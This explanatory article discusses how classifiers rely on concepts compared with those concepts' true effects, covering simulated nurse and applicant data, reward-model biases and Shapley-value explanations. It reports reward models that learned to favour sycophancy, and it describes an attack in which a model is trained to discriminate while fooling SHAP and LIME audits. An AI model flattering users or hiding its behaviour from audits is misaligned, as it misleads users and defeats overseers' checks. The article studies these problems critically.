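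The result is then limited to between 0 and 2. Other equations produce the nurse's department, licence, tenure and seniority from gender, race and age. GPT-4o turns each simulated nurse into a written interview with the HR department, and the classifier predicts the label from that text. The second world contains the job applicants.

Toker and colleagues propagate each intervention through known equations, so they can also simulate its true effect on the label.

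They tested five models. They fine-tuned DeBERTa, T5 and Qwen-2.5 on texts from the simulated worlds, and used Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o zero-shot, meaning with instructions but no training examples. For each change to a concept, they summed the absolute changes in the probabilities of the three possible labels, then averaged these sums over cases. A score of 0 means that the probabilities don't change, and 2 would mean that all the probability moves from one label to another.

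| | Violence: race | Violence: gender | Violence: age | Applicants: race | Applicants: gender | Applicants: age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True effect on the label | 0.484 | 1.271 | 1.154 | 0.636 | 0.369 | 0.913 |
| DeBERTa (fine-tuned) | 0.350 | 1.192 | 0.758 | 0.715 | 0.432 | 0.613 |
| T5 (fine-tuned) | 0.421 | 0.743 | 0.512 | 0.742 | 0.398 | 0.513 |
| Qwen-2.5 (fine-tuned) | 0.691 | 1.314 | 1.045 | 0.522 | 0.361 | 0.503 |
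| Llama-3.1 (zero-shot) | 0.224 | 0.227 | 0.226 | 0.374 | 0.283 | 0.397 |
| GPT-4o (zero-shot) | 0.724 | 0.594 | 0.300 | 0.417 | 0.208 | 0.355 |

Toker and colleagues conclude that, of the fine-tuned models, Qwen-2.5 reflects the causal structure most accurately. This is clearly true in the nurses' world, where its scores differ from the true effects by an average of 0.10 over all seven concepts, compared with 0.23 for DeBERTa and 0.34 for T5. In the applicants' world, however, DeBERTa is slightly more accurate, with an average error of 0.18 over the eight concepts, compared with 0.22 for Qwen-2.5.

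Accuracy is a poor guide to these differences. In the nurses' world, DeBERTa and Qwen-2.5 are almost equally accurate, at 73.8% and 73.4%, but they respond very differently when the nurse's department changes. The true effect of the department is 1.232, while Qwen-2.5's score for it is 1.308 and DeBERTa's is only 0.595. In the applicants' world, Qwen-2.5 comes closest to the true effect of gender, with 0.361 against 0.369, but it is also the least accurate of the three. It gets only 49% of applicants right, compared with 70% for T5, so it can hardly be said to have learned how gender matters in that world.

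Some of the applicants' effects may also be missing from the text. Human annotators who checked the applicants' statements could find or infer only 84.7% of the concept values that GPT-4o was supposed to include, compared with 97.9% for the nurses.

Toker and colleagues write that, in the zero-shot results, proprietary models are much less sensitive to demographic concepts, probably because their developers trained them to be. GPT-4o is the only proprietary model in the experiment, and one of its six scores is a clear exception. When a nurse's race changes, its score is 0.724, well above the true effect of 0.484 and higher than any other model's.

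Much of GPT-4o's score for race may come from its reaction to the nurse's department rather than to the mention of race. In the simulated world, race affects which department a nurse works in, so an intervention on race often changes the department too, say from family practice to intensive care. GPT-4o is very sensitive to the department, with a score of 1.203. To find out whether this explains the score for race, we would need an edit intervention that changes race but holds the department fixed.

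The low scores are also hard to interpret. GPT-4o's scores are far below the true effects for several concepts unrelated to demographics, such as a nurse's licence (0.279 against 0.572) and an applicant's certificates (0.227 against 0.599). Training against demographic bias wouldn't explain those gaps. A simpler explanation is that a zero-shot model has had no data from the simulated world from which to learn its equations. There is therefore no reason to expect its scores to match the true effects, and a mismatch doesn't mean the model is wrong about real nurses or applicants. The instructions to GPT-4o also described race, gender and age as factors with known links to workplace violence, so its scores partly reflect those instructions. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the results may not apply to current ones.

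The biggest limitation of the scores is that they add up absolute changes, which hides the direction of an effect. In the applicants' world, being a man slightly raises education and therefore quality, but a classifier that favoured women by the same amount would also appear to match the true effect. The scores also can't distinguish a classifier whose output always changes in the same direction from one whose output rises in half of the cases and falls in the other half, even though the average effect on the second is zero.

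In the nurses' world, a one-step increase in the race code directly lowers the violence score by 0.2 but raises it by 0.2 through the department, ignoring the rounding. Smaller effects through licence and seniority bring the net change to only about −0.1. A classifier could respond to the department and otherwise ignore race. It would then get the direction of race's effect wrong, but a sum of absolute changes would not show this.

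Absolute changes also never cancel out, so they include the classifier's reactions to irrelevant rewording. GPT-4o rewrites the whole text after each intervention and changes some sentences unrelated to the concept. Llama-3.1's scores for the seven concepts in the nurses' world all lie between 0.208 and 0.227, although the true effects range from 0.484 to 1.271. Such uniform scores could well mostly reflect the rewording. One way to check would be to have GPT-4o rewrite the texts without changing any concept and measure how much the classifier's output changes.

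The results include no true effects for the third simulated world, in which patients describe their symptoms on a forum. Toker and colleagues leave those entries blank, saying that they cannot compute a true sensitivity because interventions on symptoms don't affect the disease. Although every blank could be filled with zero, that would be the wrong target for a classifier, as with fever and flu. Facial pain is evidence of sinusitis, and the fine-tuned models' scores for it are between 0.59 and 0.71.

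## Why does a classifier rely on a concept that does not affect the label?

To train a classifier, a developer adjusts it until its outputs are as close as possible to the labels of past cases. Suppose we measure closeness by the average squared error, and the classifier already uses some other features S. Adding a concept C then lowers the smallest possible error by:

E[(E[Y | S, C] − E[Y | S])²]

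This is the average squared change in the best prediction when we learn C as well as S. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if C adds no information about the average label beyond S. The formula contains no do-operator, so it doesn't matter whether C is a cause of the label, an effect of it or neither. In the example of the marker and the genuine sign, adding the marker cuts the smallest possible error from 0.16 to about 0.075, although the marker doesn't affect the disease.

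### How a concept becomes informative without affecting the label

The most familiar way is a common cause:

concept ← common cause → label

*A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support* (Zapata Gonzalez, 2026) simulated a factory that works in batches. A larger batch needs more workers and uses more energy, but the number of workers has no effect on energy use. Someone who knew only the number of workers could still guess the energy use fairly well.

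Such a concept helps the classifier only if the common cause is missing from the input or the classifier uses that cause poorly. *Score-Based Methods for Selecting Direct Causes in Reweighted Distributions* (2026) gives an example in which the outcome depends on one treatment and a background variable. The background variable also influences a second treatment, which does not affect the outcome. The second treatment is a significant predictor in a regression on the two treatments, but not once the background variable is added.

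A concept may also be an effect of the label, like fever in the flu example:

label → concept

In Toker and colleagues' simulated medical forum, changing the headache concept changed the output of all five models, with scores between 0.36 and 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 2. Two of the five had never trained on the simulated patients, so they must have learned some association between headaches and diseases elsewhere.

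It makes sense to diagnose from symptoms, but some other effects of a label are useless in practice. Suppose a bank trains a classifier to predict loan defaults from old customer files that include notes of debt collectors' calls. Defaults cause the calls, so the notes predict old defaults almost perfectly. A new applicant's file has no such notes yet, whether or not the applicant will default.

Selection can create an association between a concept and a label that have nothing to do with each other:

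concept → inclusion in the dataset ← label

For example, a magazine receives restaurant reviews. Half are positive, half are funny, and the funny reviews are just as likely to be positive as the others. The magazine prints every review that is positive, funny or both. All the unfunny reviews it prints are positive, but only half of the funny ones are. A classifier trained on the printed reviews to predict whether a review is positive would treat humor as evidence that it is negative.

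*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a dataset in which the researchers deliberately correlated a concept with the label. Without editing any reviews, they kept only the *CEBaB* restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance and were positive, or didn't mention it and were negative. Every review that mentions ambiance in the 4,038-review training set is therefore positive, and a model trained on this set learns to predict positive sentiment when a review mentions ambiance.

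Finally, the people who make a dataset have habits:

label → annotator's wording → concept

MNLI is a large collection of sentence pairs, and the classifier predicts whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Crowdworkers wrote the second sentence to fit a given label, and an easy way to contradict something is to negate it. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) report in *UNMASK* that the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears.

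A classifier can also rely on the position of an answer in a multiple-choice exam. Moving an answer to third place doesn't make it correct, but an examiner may put correct answers there more often than elsewhere. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025), researchers altered a set of exam questions so that option C was correct 75% of the time, then used them to train a language model that reasons in internal vectors instead of words. The trained model chose C on about 70% of the questions it got wrong, compared with roughly 30% for the original model. Its accuracy on validation questions was only slightly lower.

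When annotators judge a finished text, the text affects the label rather than the reverse. A concept can then affect the recorded label without affecting what the developer wanted to record. This matters for reward models, which are classifiers that predict which of two answers a judge would prefer. Developers use their scores to train chatbots. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the judge was a language model, Gemma, which followed a written constitution that discourages sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. The reward model fitted to Gemma's choices nevertheless gave sycophancy a positive weight, so sycophancy seems to have counted in an answer's favour with Gemma.

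### Why a correlated concept may go unused

If S already contains all the information C has about the label, the formula at the start of this section gives zero, however strongly C and the label correlate. This is why the network in the bars experiment could ignore colour at 90/10, where the bar's direction was easy enough to learn.

Ravuru and Srivastava looked for the same thing in real text. They had a language model propose surface patterns from 5,000 MNLI pairs, such as negation or high word overlap between the two sentences, and kept ten that were reliably associated with one of the labels. They trained BERT and RoBERTa, a later model of the same type, on MNLI. GPT-4o then rewrote examples to remove a pattern while preserving the logical relation between the sentences. If this clearly lowered the probability of the associated label, they counted the classifier as using that pattern.

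BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. Neither used the pattern of "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second, which raised the odds of a contradiction tenfold. The count for BERT may be slightly too high because GPT-4o often removed several patterns from an example at once, so any of them could have caused a change in the output.

Ravuru and Srivastava ran the same test on BERT classifiers for the sentiment of film reviews. The candidate patterns were all based on words and raised the odds of their label about fivefold on average. Thirteen appeared often enough to test, and the test indicated that BERT used none of them. Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this, because sentiment words are how a reviewer expresses an opinion. But a rewrite that keeps a review negative has to replace a word like "awful" with something equally negative, and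 a classifier that responds to both words will give the same output. BERT may well be using the words it was tested on, since the test shows only that it doesn't depend on those particular words.

### More reliance than the data justify

In Zapata Gonzalez's factory, the number of workers should have been redundant too. The direct causes of energy use are batch size and productivity, and both were inputs. Given these two, the number of workers adds no information, so an ideal model would not use it. But Zapata Gonzalez reports that every model trained on all the variables gave it substantial importance, and attributes this to the common cause. A common cause explains why the number of workers correlates with energy use, but not why a model would rely on it when batch size is available, so this reliance is misfit in terms of the earlier decomposition.

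To see how much this mattered, Zapata Gonzalez used each model to predict energy use if every batch had 300 units. The models trained on all the variables received the new batch size and the old values of all the others. A second version of each model predicted every variable only from its direct causes and carried the change in batch size through the causal graph. The table gives the total error as a percentage of total energy use.

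| Type of model | Ordinary test, all variables | What-if test, all variables | What-if test, direct causes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized additive model | 0.22% | 10.2% | 0.41% |
| Linear regression | 0.74% | 41.5% | 6.2% |
| Symbolic regression | 0.75% | 42.4% | 0.34% |
| Neural network | 2.0% | 42.3% | 0.60% |
| XGBoost | 3.4% | 11.5% | 0.74% |
| Random forest | 7.8% | 8.7% | 0.68% |

Of the models trained on all the variables, the random forest did worst in the ordinary test and best in the what-if test. One reason may be that the what-if test paired batches of 300 with numbers of workers from batches of other sizes. The training data probably contain few or no such combinations, so the models had to extrapolate. A random forest averages the outcomes of training cases, so its output stays within the range of those outcomes, while a linear regression can extend its straight line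 beyond that range.

Personnel may not have caused all of the error. If productivity also depends on batch size, the old productivity values were also wrong, and even a model that ignored personnel would have done badly. The models in the last column also had the correct causal graph, which developers rarely have outside a simulation.

One likely reason a model uses personnel even when it has batch size is that personnel gives it a simpler formula. The factory's true equations contain sines, logarithms and interactions. Symbolic regression searches for a short equation that fits the data well, so it can easily select a formula that is slightly wrong but much shorter. Here it found one with only productivity and personnel.

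Neural networks have a similar tendency, even when they are not trained to find a short formula. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies which found that networks learn simple functions first. For example, suppose the label is +1 or −1. A genuine sign S always equals the label, while the concept C agrees with the label in 95% of cases. C is much more prominent in the input, so the classifier receives C as +3 or −3 and S as +1 or −1. The classifier's score is a weighted sum of the two, and both weights start at zero.

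The usual training method, gradient descent, changes each weight in proportion to how quickly the change would reduce the error. At the start, this rate is proportional to the average product of the feature and the label, which is 3 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 2.7 for C and 1 for S. After one small step, C contributes 3 × 2.7 = 8.1 times as much to the score as S. When the two disagree, the classifier follows C and is wrong, although S alone would always be right. Further training gradually corrects this, because the remaining mistakes are all cases where C is misleading. But a developer who is satisfied with 95% accuracy and stops early will have a classifier that relies on the concept.

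If C and S agreed in every training case, a classifier that used only C and one that used only S would both be perfect on the training data and on any test set drawn from the same source. Further training would not help, because there would be no mistakes left to learn from. The choice between the two classifiers would then depend on details like the model's architecture or its random starting weights. This problem is usually called underspecification, the name D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave it in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*.

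BERT and RoBERTa come close to this situation. Ravuru and Srivastava tested both models after the same training on MNLI. On SNLI, a similar collection, BERT was right in 80% of cases and RoBERTa in 84%. On HANS, a test set for which word overlap is a misleading guide, RoBERTa was right in 74% of cases and BERT in only 52%, hardly better than guessing. Both models had seen the same MNLI examples, so the difference most likely comes from pretraining, the earlier stage in which a language model learns from a large amount of general text.

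Small samples are another cause. Suppose a developer has ten cases and records 1,000 yes-or-no concepts for each, every one as random as a coin flip. The probability that a given concept matches the label in all ten cases, or is its opposite in all ten, is 2/1,024. The probability that at least one of the 1,000 does so is about 86%. A classifier that uses such a concept will be perfect on the training data and no better than chance on new cases. Most training sets are far larger, but they can still contain very few counterexamples. If a concept matches the label in 99.9% of 10,000 cases, the classifier has only ten cases from which it could learn not to rely on the concept.

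### Concepts with no association in the data

All the concepts discussed so far that do not affect the label are associated with it in the training data. A classifier can also rely on a concept that has no such association.

A classifier is sometimes right to rely on a concept that does not affect the label. Suppose it has to decide whether a parcel weighs more than 10 kg, given the reading on the scale and a note saying whether the parcel was weighed in a 2 kg crate. Staff use crates at random, so heavy parcels are no more likely to have one than light parcels. The note is therefore useless by itself, but it is very useful alongside the reading, because the classifier should subtract 2 kg whenever there was a crate. If the reading is 11 kg, changing the note from "no crate" to "crate" should change the answer from yes to no.

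The crate's label effect is zero because a crate doesn't change what the parcel weighs, and its association with the label is also zero. Its model effect depends on the intervention. Adding the note without changing the reading lowers the average output. A propagated intervention, which puts the parcel in a crate, also raises the reading by 2 kg, and the output stays the same.

In other cases there is no such justification. If no training photograph contains a dog, dogs cannot be associated with the label in the training data. In a simple classifier with one weight for "there is a dog", that weight does not affect the training error, so gradient descent never changes it. The first photograph with a dog will then move the score by whatever initial value the weight had. Some training methods shrink all weights towards zero, which would reduce the problem.

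A model built on a language model starts with weights from pretraining, not random ones. Christian and colleagues had reward models score every word in their vocabularies as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A reward model built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

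They then trained their own pairs of reward models, one on Llama and one on Gemma, with identical data and settings. The Llama version still ranked words about personal achievement higher, while the Gemma version ranked words about relationships higher. In a run on about 77,000 preferences, the gap shrank during roughly the first third of training and then stopped shrinking. Removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 preferences. A large gap remained in another pair of models, which other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 preferences with a method that preserves more of the original language model.

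The preference data may still have contained an association between, say, love and being the preferred answer, but any such association was the same for both models, so it can't explain the difference between them. The experiment covers mostly single words, and Christian and colleagues did not ask people which words they would choose, so we can't tell which model is further from human preferences.

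### Reward models and style

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite chatbot answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. For each feature, people compared 100 pairs of answers, with three judgements per pair, and reward models scored the same pairs. Because only one feature is meant to differ within a pair, people's choices reflect its label effect and the reward models' scores reflect its model effect.

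On average over the five features, people slightly disliked the responses with more of the feature (a correlation of −0.12 between having more of it and being chosen), while the reward models tended to score them higher (+0.36). But the results differed a lot by feature. People liked lists about as much as the reward models did, so list formatting does affect the label. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the majority of people in more than half of the pairs.

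The training data explain only part of this. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, where one answer had jargon and the other didn't, annotators had chosen the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time, which is barely more than chance. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that the models amplify such slight imbalances. This is plausible, but all of their reward models started from pretrained language models, which may have already favoured jargon. To separate the two explanations, somebody would have to train the same base models on preference data in which annotators chose the answer with jargon exactly half the time.

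*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics, where padding an answer doesn't change whether it is correct. Each question had a correct answer of about 170 words, an incorrect one of about 180 and a padded correct one of about 480. An older reward model could not distinguish the short correct answers from the incorrect ones, but usually scored the padded correct answers above the incorrect ones, so it was evidently responding to length.

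Several newer reward models had the opposite fault. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and these models chose the correct answer less often when it was padded. A lower score for padding can be reasonable, since some readers may dislike a 480-word answer to a school problem, but a reward model that prefers a wrong answer because the right one is long puts too much weight on length. The models also penalized expressions of doubt. When the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

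### Concepts that affect the label but go unused

A classifier may also ignore a concept that does affect the label, even when the input shows it clearly. This is often harmless because another part of the input provides the relevant information. For example, rain causes accidents by making roads wet, so a classifier that already has a good measurement of road wetness doesn't need the rainfall figure. Editing that figure alone won't change the output, whereas real rain would wet the road and change both the output and the number of accidents.

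The problem is more serious when the classifier replaces the cause with something that merely accompanies it. The symbolic regression in the factory study used personnel in its formula instead of batch size, so setting every batch to 300 units, with the other inputs unchanged, had no effect on its predictions. A manager who relied on the formula would conclude that batch size does not affect energy use.

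Penalties for complexity can also make a model ignore a cause. Suppose a model's output is a weighted sum of two unrelated concepts, each scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their true effects on the outcome are 1 and 0.2. Without a penalty, the best weights are 1 and 0.2. A common method, the lasso, minimizes half the average squared error plus a constant λ times the sum of the absolute weights. This moves each weight towards zero by λ, stopping at zero. With λ = 0.25, the weights become 0.75 and 0, so the model ignores the second concept. If two concepts carry nearly the same information, such a penalty may keep only one, and not necessarily the cause.

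Developers sometimes deliberately suppress a model's response to a concept, which works best when the concept should never matter. In *From Constitutions to Control*, a larger penalty on sycophancy in the reward made language models' ratings of a text depend much less on whether the user claimed to like it. The improvement held for three models and for types of text not in the training data. The ratings lost no useful information, because the user's opinion has no effect on how good a text is.

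Length is different because it sometimes does affect which answer people prefer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites experiments by Bu and colleagues in which two methods made reward models less sensitive to length, one of them by balancing the lengths in the training data. On questions for which annotators favoured the longer answer, the failure rate more than doubled. Bharadwaj and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained reward models on extra examples in which the answer with the exaggerated feature always lost. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists, which people do like.

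Ravuru and Srivastava found the same trade-off in classifiers for toxic comments, which tend to treat any mention of certain groups, such as religious minorities, as a sign of toxicity. They compared two versions of a method for weakening this association, one targeting patterns that included the groups' names and the other targeting only insults. The first version flagged fewer harmless comments that mentioned the groups, but it also missed more toxic comments aimed at them.

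## How do the two effects get mistaken for each other?

Most people who want to know what a concept does never see either effect. They see a bar chart or a heat map from an explanation tool, which gives each feature of the input an importance score. A feature is one entry in the input, such as an applicant's income, and it often records a concept directly. The word "importance" leaves open what the feature is important for, so readers supply that themselves. They can go wrong in four ways:

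- taking an association for the model effect
- taking the model effect for a fact about the world
- judging an explanation to be faithful, meaning accurate about the classifier, because it agrees with expert knowledge
- judging a classifier to be sound because its explanation looks plausible

### Associations reported as model effects

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites a criminal-justice model whose explanation made it seem to depend on a defendant's race. The model more likely depended on age, which was correlated with race in that dataset. If one racial group has more young defendants, a model that uses only age will give that group different scores on average. Similarly, an X-ray classifier that ignores the marker can still give higher scores to patients with the marker. TCAV's high scores for a bar colour that the network ignored are a similar mistake.

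Shapley values, one of the most popular kinds of importance score, can give credit to a feature that the model ignores, depending on a single technical choice.

### How Shapley values work

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for one case and its average output. We start with the average output, which is our best guess when we know none of the features. We then reveal the features one at a time and record how much each one changes the expected output. These changes depend on the order, so a feature's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders.

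The difficulty is that a model needs a complete input. We can't run it on an applicant whose income we know and whose age we don't, so we have to fill in the missing age many times and average the outputs. There are two common ways to do this:

- Conditioning draws the missing values from cases that share the known ones. If we know that someone is two metres tall, we fill in the weights of very tall people.
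- Breaking the dependence draws the missing values from all cases, so the two-metre person gets the weights of people of every height.

The two methods agree when the features are independent, but can differ a lot otherwise. Lundberg and Lee, who introduced the popular SHAP software in 2017, defined its scores by conditioning. Because these scores are hard to compute, they approximated them by treating the features as independent.

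*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues that SHAP's approximation was right, and that researchers who tried to improve SHAP by conditioning more accurately made it worse. In the paper's example, two features are always equal: both are 1 in half of the cases and 0 in the other half. The model's output equals the first feature and ignores the second.

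When both features are 1, the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, so there is 0.5 to divide between them. If we condition on the second feature being 1, the first must also be 1, so the expected output rises from 0.5 to 1. The second feature therefore gets the full 0.5 if we reveal it first and nothing if we reveal it last. Its Shapley value is the average of the two, 0.25, although the model never uses it. If we break the dependence, the second feature gives no information about the first, and its Shapley value is 0.

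Janzing and colleagues' causal argument separates a person's real features from the numbers entered into the model. Age and income may be related in the world, but we can enter any age with any income. The entered numbers are the only causes of the output, so an intervention on the known ones requires filling in the missing ones from all cases. Janzing and colleagues stress that this argument concerns only the technical system, and that its outcome variable is the algorithm's output, not a property of the outside world. A Shapley value of this kind is therefore built from edit interventions and measures a model effect.

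Their experiments add less than the argument does. They used linear models and defined a feature's true contribution as its weight multiplied by its distance from its mean. Shapley values that break the dependence between features came closer to this figure than conditional Shapley values did. But for a linear model, breaking the dependence gives this figure by definition, apart from sampling error, so the result was almost guaranteed.

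Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, goes further and calls conditioning fundamentally flawed. When we fill in weight from a known height, conditioning works as if height caused weight, and when we fill in height from a known weight, it works as if the reverse were true. The Shapley value then averages over these two incompatible assumptions.

### The objection about impossible inputs

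The main objection to breaking the dependence is that it creates cases that never occur. Rozenfeld's example is a model that uses a person's age and whether they have a driving licence. The method will eventually give a licence to someone too young to have one. The training data contains no such person, so the model's output is a guess.

Rozenfeld accepts this but treats it as a practical problem caused by sparse data or by models that extrapolate badly, which is partly right. Anyone can run the model on a twelve-year-old driver, and the output is a fact about the model. But if no such person ever applies, an average that includes many of them is a poor description of the model's behaviour on actual applicants.

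A developer with a reason to hide something can also exploit the gap. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes an attack by Slack and colleagues on SHAP and on LIME, another explanation tool. Both tools query the model with many unrealistic inputs. Slack and colleagues showed that a developer can train a model to discriminate on realistic inputs but not on the unrealistic ones, so that the explanation doesn't reveal the discrimination.

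### Using the causes among the features

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, take a third position. They also intervene on the known features, but they let the intervention change whatever those features cause in the real world. In their example, the season affects the temperature, and a model predicts bicycle rentals from the temperature alone. They compare two 13-degree days, one in autumn and one in winter. Breaking the dependence between season and temperature gives the season no credit and explains both days the same way, although 13 degrees is cold for the autumn day and mild for the winter one.

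Suppose the yearly average is 15 degrees, the winter average is 5 and the average for that part of autumn is 17. The model predicts 20 more rentals for each extra degree, so on both 13-degree days it predicts 40 fewer than average. The main version of the causal method averages over both orders of revealing the season and the temperature. It assigns −100 to the season and +60 to the temperature in winter, and +20 and −60 in autumn, so both pairs add up to −40.

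Breaking the dependence corresponds to an edit intervention, and Heskes and colleagues' method corresponds to a propagated one. Conditioning corresponds to neither. It would also attribute an effect to season here, but it would do so even if temperature and season merely shared a common cause. The causal method requires its users to know which features affect which, and it still explains only the predicted rentals rather than the actual ones.

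### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right way to fill in missing features depends on the goal. They recommend breaking the dependence between features to explain a particular model, and conditioning on the known features to learn about the process that produced the data. They support this with three tests.

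In the first, Chen and colleagues used health data on 25,535 Americans and trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. The model never received body-mass index. When they broke the dependence, body-mass index got a score of zero. When they conditioned, it got a substantial share of the credit, and the scores of the other features fell. They suggest that conditioning could reveal when a model depends implicitly on a sensitive feature its developers removed, but add that a simple check of correlations could do this too.

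The score for body-mass index measures an association, though, so it shouldn't be read as the model effect or as a propagated effect. Losing weight will probably also shrink someone's waist, which would change the output. But conditioning would give body-mass index the same score if it were correlated with waist size for some other reason and losing weight had no effect on the waist.

The second test used loans from the lending site LendingClub. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict default and ranked each applicant's features by their Shapley values. They then set up to ten features to their averages, starting at the top of the ranking, and recorded the predicted odds of default. The odds fell much faster when the ranking used the Shapley values that break the dependence between features. This was to be expected, because for a linear score, that Shapley value is exactly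 how much the score changes when we set the feature to its average.

In the third, more informative test, Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They fitted a lasso, which sets many weights to zero, and ranked the genes by the average size of their Shapley values. The ranking based on conditional Shapley values included more of the 40 causal genes at every cutoff.

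This happened because the lasso can keep a correlated gene in place of a causal one. Suppose two genes have a correlation of 0.9, only the first affects the response, and the lasso keeps only the second. For a patient in whom both genes are equally far above average, a formula in Rozenfeld's paper gives the unused causal gene 45% of the credit under conditioning. Breaking the dependence between the genes would give it none. But if the lasso keeps the causal gene instead, conditioning gives 45% of the credit to the other gene, which doesn't affect the response.

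Conditioning can therefore widen a shortlist for laboratory experiments, and Chen and colleagues recommend it for choosing genes to test further. But an elastic net, a related method that keeps groups of correlated genes together, worked about as well when the team broke the dependence. It took seconds to fit, while conditioning took six hours of computation.

### Why "true to the data" is not the label effect

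Chen and colleagues describe the aim of the gene test as understanding "an underlying causal relationship", which makes it sound as if one kind of Shapley value measures the model effect and the other the label effect. But in their simulation, only genes and random noise caused the drug response, so any gene associated with the response was either a cause or correlated with one. In real patients, the disease or an earlier treatment may change the activity of many genes. Conditioning would also give credit to those genes, although changing their activity might not affect the response to the drug.

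The two classifiers in the earlier example of the marker and the genuine sign show exactly how the two effects differ. For a patient with both the sign and the marker, the table gives the marker's share of the gap between each classifier's output and the average output of 0.5.

| Classifier | Marker's label effect | Marker's model effect | Shapley value, conditioning | Shapley value, dependence broken |
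|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign only | 0 | 0 | 0.072 | 0 |
| Sign and marker | 0 | 0.665 | 0.286 | 0.333 |

When the classifier ignores the marker, breaking the dependence gives the marker no credit, which is correct. Conditioning gives it 0.072, so a concept that affects neither the classifier nor the disease appears to matter. In the second row, the classifier uses the marker and both methods correctly give it credit, but neither figure reflects the label effect.

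Conditioning could not have found the label effect, because its formula contains only the classifier and the distribution of the inputs, not the label Y. If the marker did cause the disease and all the correlations stayed the same, neither Shapley value would change.

### Model effects read as facts about the world

Sarpong and Commey list three misreadings that they say have appeared in published applied papers, which they don't name. One of them, "Feature i is more important than feature j for the underlying phenomenon," clearly mistakes an effect on the model for a fact about the world. Calling the effects of edited reviews on their readers "real-world effects" can lead to a similar misreading.

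Another misreading is that increasing a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's score. This is a mistake about the model rather than the world. Suppose a linear model gives a feature a weight of 2, and an applicant's value for that feature is 3 units above average. The feature's Shapley value, calculated with the dependence between features broken, is 6, but increasing the feature by one unit would change the output by only 2.

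The claim about the underlying phenomenon needs strong assumptions about how the data arose. We can test the claim about what one more unit does to the output without them, by changing the input and running the model again. Sarpong and Commey treat all these claims as needing such assumptions.

A correct score can also mislead because the feature isn't associated with the label. Afroogh and colleagues give the example of a loan model that uses age only to correct other features, much as the parcel classifier used the note about the crate. A high score for age is correct here because the model does use age, though they count such scores among the failures of explanation tools. The error occurs when a reader concludes that age affects default, or even that it predicts default.

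### Advice to a rejected applicant

In *From What Ifs to Insights*, Shmueli, Martens and colleagues (2025) compare how causal research and explanations of models use "what if" questions. They suggest that such explanations are most valuable for recourse, which means telling people what they would have needed to get a different decision, for instance after a bank rejects their loan application. They also warn that the recommended changes may have no causal effect on the outcome.

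Suppose a lender's records show that 20% of customers with one bank account default, compared with 10% of those with two or more. The only reason for the difference is that people with steady jobs tend to have more accounts. The lender's classifier is given the number of accounts but not job status, and the lender rejects anyone whose predicted risk is above 15%.

A rejected applicant with one account asks what to change. If the question is about the model, the correct answer is to open another account. The predicted risk falls from 20% to 10% and the applicant gets the loan, but the real risk is still 20%. If 1,000 applicants follow this advice, the lender will expect 100 defaults and get 200. The extra defaults cost the lender money and harm the borrowers, who have been told they are a good risk.

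Chen and colleagues' loan test would count this advice as a success, because it measured only the predicted odds. It also treated every feature as one an applicant can set to the average while holding the others fixed. Real actions often change several features. An applicant who needs a higher income may change jobs, which resets their time with the current employer to zero. If the classifier also gives higher scores for long employment, the applicant's score may fall.

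Some recourse methods aim to change the outcome instead of the score. In *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse* (2023), König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup distinguish between being accepted and improving. They recommend only actions that make the desired outcome more likely, and they design the decision system to stay accurate after people act on the advice. In the lending example, their method would not recommend a second account, because opening one has no effect on repayment. It might recommend paying off other debts first, if that makes repayment more likely.

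This approach requires knowing what affects repayment, which a lender can't learn from the classifier. It may also leave some applicants with no useful advice, even though an easy change would get them the loan. They may still want to know about that change, for example to argue that the lender should not count bank accounts at all.

### Agreement with experts is not faithfulness

The two remaining errors start from a plausible explanation. Suppose a heat map for an X-ray classifier highlights the lungs, and a radiologist approves. The classifier may be using the lungs, or it may be using the marker even though the heat map highlights the lungs. Afroogh and colleagues attribute this kind of approval to confirmation bias, in which people assume that the model relied on whatever they would have considered significant.

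How much we learn from the heat map depends on how often the tool highlights the lungs for each kind of classifier. Suppose half of such classifiers use the lungs and half use the marker, and the tool highlights the lungs for 90% of those that use the lungs and 60% of those that use the marker. Then a heat map that highlights the lungs raises the probability that the classifier uses them only from 50% to 60%.

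Some tools may be even less informative. Sarpong and Commey recount a test by Adebayo and colleagues, who replaced a trained network's weights with random ones. This erased everything the network had learned, so its heat maps should have changed substantially. Two methods, guided backpropagation and deconvolution, failed the test. If a map looks much the same after this change, its agreement with an expert can't be evidence about what the network learned.

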